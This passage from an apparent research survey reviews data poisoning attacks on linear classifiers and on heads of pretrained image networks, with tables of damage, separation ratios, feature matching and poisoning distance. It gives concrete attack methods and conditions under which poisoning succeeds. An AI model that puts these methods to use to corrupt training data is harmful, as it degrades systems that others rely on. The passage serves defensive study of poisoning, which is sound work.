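At ε = 0.03, the best attack on Dogfish raised test error from 0.8% to 31.8%, which by itself would make Dogfish look almost as vulnerable as Enron. But error on the clean training data reached only 6.5%. Suya and colleagues concluded that the attack had overfitted to the test set, which the attacker could see, so they counted errors on the training data too.

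### Separation, spread and room for poison

The last two columns of the table come from the clean model's scores, the weighted sums of features it uses to make predictions. *Sep* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. *SD* is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, pooled over both classes. *Size* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores in the feasible set. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales all three quantities by the same factor, so their ratios can be compared across datasets.

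A high Sep/SD means few clean points lie near the boundary, so a target model has to misclassify points with large margins, and each of these errors adds a lot of clean loss. A high Sep/Size means poisoned points can't lie much further out than the clean data, which limits the gap between the clean model's loss and the target's.

Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack exactly for a simple case with one feature. The two classes are equally common and have normal distributions with the same spread. The model's weight must be 1 or −1, and the victim also chooses a constant that sets the boundary's position. If the attacker can use feature values from −u to u, the best attack places all the poison at the two ends, with the label +1 at −u and −1 at u.

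Poisoning can change the victim's model in only two ways. It can reverse the model's weight, which makes the model misclassify nearly everything it used to get right, or it can leave the weight unchanged and move the boundary.

Suppose the classes have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred at −d and d. The clean model has a loss of 1 + u on each poisoned point when its boundary is at zero, and the reversed model has none. The victim therefore reverses its weight when the reversed model's excess clean loss is at most ε × (1 + u), which is the inequality from the first section. At ε = 0.03, this gives:

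| d | Clean error | Excess clean loss of reversed model | Smallest u that allows reversal | Sep/Size at that u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.83 | 27 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.61 | 53 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.92 | 96 | 0.021 |

Below the required u, the attacker can do very little. With d = 2, the best attack moves the boundary by 0.12 and raises the error from 2.28% to 2.36%. Just above the required u, the error jumps to 97.7%. So a wider feasible set can make a completely different target reachable, even if the number of poisoned points stays the same.

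In this example, reversal needs a Sep/Size of about 0.02 or less. Both versions of Enron fall below that value and the other five datasets lie above it. This is only suggestive, because real victims have many features and can shrink their weights, which the theorem doesn't allow, and the attacks on Enron didn't reverse the victim's predictions.

For other data, Suya and colleagues give only an upper bound, based on the same reasoning as the 2017 certificates. By minimising it, they found that no attack at ε = 0.03 could push an SVM's error above about 20.1% on MNIST 1 and 7, or above 34.9% on Dogfish. Their best attacks reached only 3.6% and 8.7%, so the bounds don't rule out much stronger attacks.

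The bound also restricts the choice of target. If the victim can't have an error above 20.1%, it can't learn a target with an error of 70%. Such a target can only serve as a direction to aim in. (Like the 2017 certificates, the bound is only approximate for test error.)

The two ratios don't rank every dataset correctly. Dogfish has a higher Sep/SD than MNIST 4 and 9 but a larger rise in error. Adult's value of 9.65 is calculated only from test points that the clean model classifies correctly. Including the misclassified points lowers it to 1.45, close to Enron's value, although Adult's error rises by only 3.2 percentage points. Suya and colleagues leave those points out on the grounds that a poisoned model can't turn an existing error into a new one.

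### Changing the data and the feasible set

A comparison of seven datasets can't show which property causes the difference, so Suya and colleagues also altered MNIST 1 and 7 and repeated their attacks on the SVM. They first let poisoned pixels range from 0 to c instead of from 0 to 1. The clean data and clean model stayed the same, so only the room for poison changed:

| c | Sep/Size | Rise in error |
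|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

No real image has pixels above 1, but the experiment helps explain a conflict with the previous section's results. In that section, a target made by parameter corruption led to 24 points of damage against logistic regression on the same two digits at ε = 0.03, while the best attack here caused 1.8. The earlier attack could place poisoned points outside the pixel range, and that extra room makes this dataset easier to poison. The two experiments also used different kinds of target, so they don't show how much of the difference came from the range.

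Next, they changed the clean data by replacing points far from the boundary with copies of the 3% of correctly classified points nearest to it. With ten copies of each, the rise in error grew from 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points, while clean error stayed at about 1%. The theory predicts this, but Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

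Filters work partly by shrinking the feasible set. On Enron, a filter based on distance from the class centres raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at 1.18. Poisoning still raised the error by 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without the filter. On MNIST 4 and 9, Sep/Size is a similar 0.14 without any filter, but poisoning raises the error by just 6.6 points. The classes there are much better separated relative to their spread, so an attacker has fewer easily induced errors to choose from.

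On MNIST digits 1 and 7, Suya and colleagues had to raise ε to 0.1 before poisoning did enough damage for a filter to prevent. The same kind of filter then cut the rise in error from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0.

A victim can also improve separation by using better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from a pretrained neural network. As they trained the network for longer, both Sep/SD and Sep/Size rose and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the rise in error was −0.98. When they left trucks and ships out of the network's training data, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

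### Targets for the last layer of a pretrained model

A victim who uses a pretrained network often keeps its layers fixed and trains only a new linear layer, the *head*, on top of them. The attacker then needs a target only for the head. The head's training loss is convex, so a target where the gradient is zero is a model the victim would learn.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) made each target by corrupting the weights of a head trained on clean data with a single GradPC step at ε_w = 1. They then used gradient canceling to build poisoned images, which kept their original labels. They assumed the attacker could not tamper with the pretrained layers.

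They tested two ways of using a pretrained network. In what they call *fine-tuning*, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels, then trained the head on the same images with labels. In *transfer learning*, the network had learned from ImageNet, and the victim trained the head on a different dataset. The table gives damage in percentage points at ε = 0.03:

| Pretrained network and victim's data | Target's damage | Gradient canceling, no limits | Gradient canceling, images kept similar | Feature matching |
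|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (fine-tuning) | 36.56 | 29.54 | 2.50 | 6.30 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 43.64 | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 46.53 | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 44.55 | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 38.51 | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 50.13 | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

(CLIP is a network trained on pairs of images and text, not on ImageNet. PatchCamelyon contains scans of lymph node tissue in two classes.)

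Without limits on the images, the attack did 81% to 98% of the target's damage, but the poisoned images looked like noise. Their pixel values were about 100 times as large as normal for fine-tuning and about 290 times as large for transfer learning to CIFAR-10. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to the normal range and penalised differences from the original images, the attack lost most of its effect. Even at ε = 1, it did only 14.4 points of damage in fine-tuning and 17.0 in transfer learning to CIFAR-10.

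To find out where the difficulty lay, they let the attacker add poisoned features directly, bypassing the pretrained layers. At ε = 0.03, this lowered accuracy by 36.61 points in fine-tuning and 43.02 in transfer learning to CIFAR-10. Three poisoned points per hundred were therefore enough to make the head perform almost as badly as the target. The difficulty was in finding ordinary-looking images that the fixed layers would turn into the required features.

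With *feature matching*, the attacker tries to solve this problem in stages. The attacker first computes the poisoned features. For each one, the attacker then picks the clean image with the closest features and adjusts it to bring its features closer, with a penalty for changing the image too much. This did more damage than applying the limits directly to gradient canceling. A weaker penalty raised the damage in fine-tuning from 6.30 to 14.37 points, but people could easily recognise the poisoned images.

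In the table, the transfer learning results for feature matching exclude poisoned images with abnormally large pixel values. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-50, those images made up 12% of the poison, and removing them cut the damage from 21.53 points to 7.21. After this simple filter, the damage on CIFAR-10 differed by less than one point between transfer learning and fine-tuning, although Lu and colleagues describe transfer learning as more vulnerable.

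They suggest that the change of dataset makes transfer learning more vulnerable, and the damage was indeed greatest on PatchCamelyon, which differs most from ImageNet. However, the target model there has an error of about 71% on a two-class problem, so a user could again recover useful predictions by reversing them. The attack that kept the images similar to the originals gave the victim an error of about 32%, which is more useful to the attacker.

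The experiments used one target for each case, so they don't show whether GradPC gives the best target when the images must look ordinary. A less damaging target might need features that real images can produce more easily. An attacker could test this by generating several heads and comparing the damage after feature matching, instead of the damage from the heads themselves.

Fixed layers also weaken attacks that need no target. In one of these, *unlearnable examples*, the attacker adds a little noise to every training image. The attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 74.84 points when the victim trained the whole network from scratch, but by 7.55 points when the victim trained only the head.

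### Distance and budget as predictors of difficulty

Some recent work doesn't treat the choice of target as a separate problem. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning algorithms into six groups: heuristic attacks, label flipping, feature-space attacks, bilevel optimisation, influence-based methods and generative attacks. None is defined by how the attacker picks a target model. The two 2026 papers on bilevel poisoning mentioned in the first section also start from a formulation that needs no target.

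*Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) computes target parameters, but uses them to predict how hard an attack will be. The attacks it studies are targeted, and each is meant to make the model give one test image a particular wrong label, so the results apply only indirectly to indiscriminate poisoning.

For each image and wrong label, they compute the gradient of the clean model's loss for that label. They then find the smallest single step against the gradient that makes the model give the wrong answer. The size of this step is the *poisoning distance*, δ, and the changed model is the target. They compute the threshold τ from this target, using the version for more than two classes. Neither calculation requires poisoned data.

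Xu and colleagues compared these predictions with gradient matching attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker slightly altered 1% of the training images and kept their labels. For each of the ten classes, they chose 100 test images, tried all nine wrong labels for each image and repeated each attack on eight newly initialised models, for a total of 72,000 attacks.

If δ and τ predict difficulty, both should be higher for wrong labels that are hard to induce. The table compares the hardest and easiest wrong label for five of the ten true classes:

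| True class | Success rate, hardest and easiest | δ, hardest and easiest | τ, hardest and easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 60%, 84% | 0.114, 0.097 | 0.0024, 0.0014 |
| Ship | 67%, 93% | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.0034, 0.0023 |
| Cat | 92%, 99% | 0.093, 0.095 | 0.0005, 0.0004 |
| Dog | 91%, 98% | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.0010, 0.0025 |
| Horse | 69%, 87% | 0.106, 0.137 | 0.0008, 0.0012 |

The distance δ and the measure τ each ordered the two labels correctly for eight of the ten classes. δ failed for cat and horse, and τ for dog and horse. These are averages over many images, and the values for single images varied widely, often by more than the difference between the two labels.

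The average τ was also well below the attacker's budget of 0.01 in every case, yet success rates ranged from 57% to 99%. So τ was useful for comparing labels, but a budget above τ didn't guarantee success. In the previous section, τ also didn't predict how much damage indiscriminate attacks would do at ε = 0.03.

Another measure separated easy images from hard ones more reliably. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly during training. A car that the models classified correctly 99.9% of the time was vulnerable to 22% of attacks, while another that they classified correctly 2.8% of the time was vulnerable to 99%. But this measure gives the same value for every wrong label, and δ and τ gave a finer ranking among images with similar values.

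Suya and colleagues point out that an indiscriminate attacker must affect many test points with the same poisoned set, though attacks on different points may need different poisoned data. The attacker therefore can't just pick the easiest test images and add up the predicted errors. A target model's error rate accounts for this constraint because it counts only mistakes that a single set of weights can make together.
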